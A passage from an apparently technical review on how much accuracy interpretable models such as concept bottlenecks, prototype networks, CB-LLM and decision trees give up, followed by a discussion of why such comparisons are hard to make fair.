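| Images | ProtoPNet with ResNet-34, birds | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 |
| Images | Concept bottleneck, trained jointly, birds | 82.5% | 80.1% | 2.4 |
| Images | Neural-backed tree, ImageNet | 77.23% | 76.60% | 0.6 |
| Language | CB-LLM with corrected scores, film reviews | 94.6% | 94.1% | 0.5 |
| Language | Sparse transformer, Python code | same loss | same loss | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |

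Interpretability seems to reduce accuracy no more for images than for tabular data. This doesn't contradict Rudin's expectation that simple models do well only on noisy tabular data, because the image methods are not simple models. Apart from the soft tree, each keeps a deep network and constrains only part of it. For language, CB-LLM loses little accuracy when sorting texts into a few classes, but predicting the next word is much harder. For that task, the table has only an estimate of the extra computation.

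### Why these figures are hard to compare

The accuracy loss depends on the baseline as much as on the interpretable model. Vidal and colleagues' tree lost only 0.1 points because it copied a forest of ten small trees, whereas GENESIM's tree lost 3.4 points against XGBoost, a much stronger ensemble. The figure for cost-complexity pruning compares a pruned tree with an unpruned one, so it does not measure the gap to an ensemble. The concept bottleneck's accuracy loss rises from 2.4 to 3.7 points if the network it is compared with also learns from concept labels.

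Unequal tuning can reverse a ranking. Earlier work found that IGANN, the additive model built from neural networks, could outperform explainable boosting machines. Billa and colleagues found the opposite, and point out that the earlier comparison did not allow boosting machines to use pairs of features. In the KernelICL experiments, Miftachov and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ or the number of neighbours for each data set but ran CatBoost and the other standard methods with default settings, so a tuned CatBoost might have come closer.

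Small data sets make accuracy comparisons noisy and may favour simple models. On the diabetes data, KernelICL with five neighbours was 75.3% accurate and ordinary nearest neighbours 68.8%, a difference of ten patients out of 154. Results from a few hundred cases are also weak evidence of how models would compare on a few million, where a complex model overfits less.

The measured change in accuracy also depends on the task. For example, the part filters would show a gain instead of a loss if the table used the test with six animals.

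Similar losses of accuracy in percentage points can also raise the error rate by very different proportions. The concept bottleneck lost 2.4 points on birds, which raised its error rate by about a seventh, from 17.5% to 19.9%. The part filters lost 3.3 points, which more than tripled their error rate.

Finally, the methods differ in the kind of interpretability they offer. A reader can work through a pruned tree with six leaves from start to finish. KernelICL and the neural-backed tree have two of the smallest accuracy losses in the table, but their readable steps use features that a deep network computes and nobody can read. Researchers also disagree about how interpretable decision trees are. They rated low under Kruschel and colleagues' criteria, a result that Billa and colleagues find counter-intuitive.
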